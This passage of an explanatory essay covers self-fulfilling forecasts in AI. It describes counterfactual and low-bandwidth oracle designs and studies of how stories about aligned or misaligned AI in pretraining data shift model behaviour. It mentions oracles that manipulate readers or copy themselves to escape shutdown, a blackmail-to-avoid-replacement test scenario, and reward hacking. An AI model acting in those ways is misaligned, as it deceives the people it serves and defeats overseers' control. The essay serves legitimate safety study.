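How developers train the system also matters. An AI that works out how readers will react can steer them deliberately, whereas one merely retrained on past outcomes does not plan in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such retraining leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. But when more than one forecast would be honest, it may still reach the wrong one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50 per cent eventually leads to 10 per cent, while a first forecast of 70 per cent leads to 90, so what happens to the bank depends on where the training happened to start.

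One possible remedy, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to have several predictors compete for zero-sum scores. A predictor that earns points only for doing better than its rivals gains nothing by making the outcome easier for everybody to predict.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle writes down its forecast.
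2. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast from everyone. They call this an *erasure* and make it rare.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the actual result and scores the forecast against it.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a score of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.

The oracle earns points only for forecasts that nobody reads, and these cannot influence events. A forecast that people read scores zero regardless of its content, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. The oracle therefore scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

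In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, this is a correct *private* prediction that people then publish, like the $50 potato forecast that led to a price of $55.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed in a small experiment how a forecast can change its own outcome. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors did not see the prediction, the profits were fixed at values from 0 to 25. If they saw it, a company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of whatever the network predicted. So a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if investors saw a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that investors did not see, but not on those they saw.

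The design is safe partly because it doesn't try to make forecasts that stay accurate once they are published. This may be acceptable, since people often want to know what will happen if they do nothing. A forecast that a bank will fail unless somebody intervenes is useful even if it leads someone to intervene.

But the safety depends on the automatic system being able to check the answer. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment in the erased cases, or the oracle won't be trained to answer well. The oracle also learns only from erased cases, so if one answer in a thousand is erased, developers need about a thousand questions for each answer it learns from.

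After an erasure, people must not ask another oracle the same question. If they do, the original oracle does best by predicting a world in which they read the other oracle's answer, and the two can influence the world through each other's forecasts. The same thing can happen if separate companies run their own oracles on the same question, because erasing one company's forecast doesn't hide its rival's. The companies could avoid this by agreeing to erase their answers at the same time, but rivals may not want to.

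The oracle must also aim only at the score for the current question. A commenter in the online discussion *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody reads and acts on it. The reply was that the design assumes an oracle that pursues nothing beyond the current question. Another commenter worried that an oracle might reason like the copies in a prisoner's dilemma and treat its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles have already said. It is an open question whether training can reliably produce a system without such long-term aims. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* asked why we should expect to be able to shut the oracle down, since an intelligent one might copy itself while it is still thinking.

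Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. People still read every answer, so a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. If the oracle has to name the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy whichever one it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where an unlikely answer becomes likely because the oracle gave it.

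### Training on predictions of misaligned AI

A language model can also be the subject of a forecast in its own training data. Developers *pretrain* these models on huge amounts of internet text, including predictions that AI systems will deceive people or seek power. Developers later instruct the models to act as AI assistants. Some researchers worry that the models will then behave as predicted, an outcome they call *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

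In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news stories and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

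The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation, such as designing a successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers had written artificial documents for 2,671 of the questions, and used the rest, which came from textbooks, to test whether the effects would carry over.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
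|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of misaligned AI had a small effect, which did not carry over to the textbook questions. Choosing at random would give the misaligned answer half the time, so the 51 per cent does not show a strong preference for misbehaviour. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm. The stories of aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it did carry over to the textbook questions.

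Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on the misaligned stories now also did better than the ordinary one, so in this case the forecast of misalignment was slightly self-defeating. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

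This improvement may not last. *Alignment Pretraining*, a forum post about the study of the same name, reports that further training on other, harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier rates of misalignment.

The models were small and far behind the best ones, and they only chose between two written options. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance. The models that had read aligned stories also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

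OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on a larger model. Researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, trained another on as many misaligned ones, and left a third unchanged. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and programming, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies came out in the expected order, but the differences were much smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.

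The pattern disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, including a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, both copies trained on stories did at least as well as the copy trained on none. When the models carried out tasks on their own, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that stories of either kind may make alignment more prominent for the model, but also that the number of documents may have been too small.

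*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* was published by the AI Futures Project, which is known for its scenarios of AI takeover and so has an interest in the question. It accepts the basic idea but doubts that it will matter much in practice. It discusses an experiment on reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how people grade its work. The researchers added the documents by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that gives a text far more influence than it would have as part of a huge collection. Simple training afterwards removed most of the bad behaviour.

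The criticism of fine-tuning does not apply to Tice and colleagues' main experiment, because they spread their documents throughout pretraining. But those documents made up 1 per cent of the text and closely matched the test questions.

Unlike economic forecasters, developers can also choose what the model reads, so they don't need to persuade anyone to stop publishing gloomy predictions. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding aligned stories only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.
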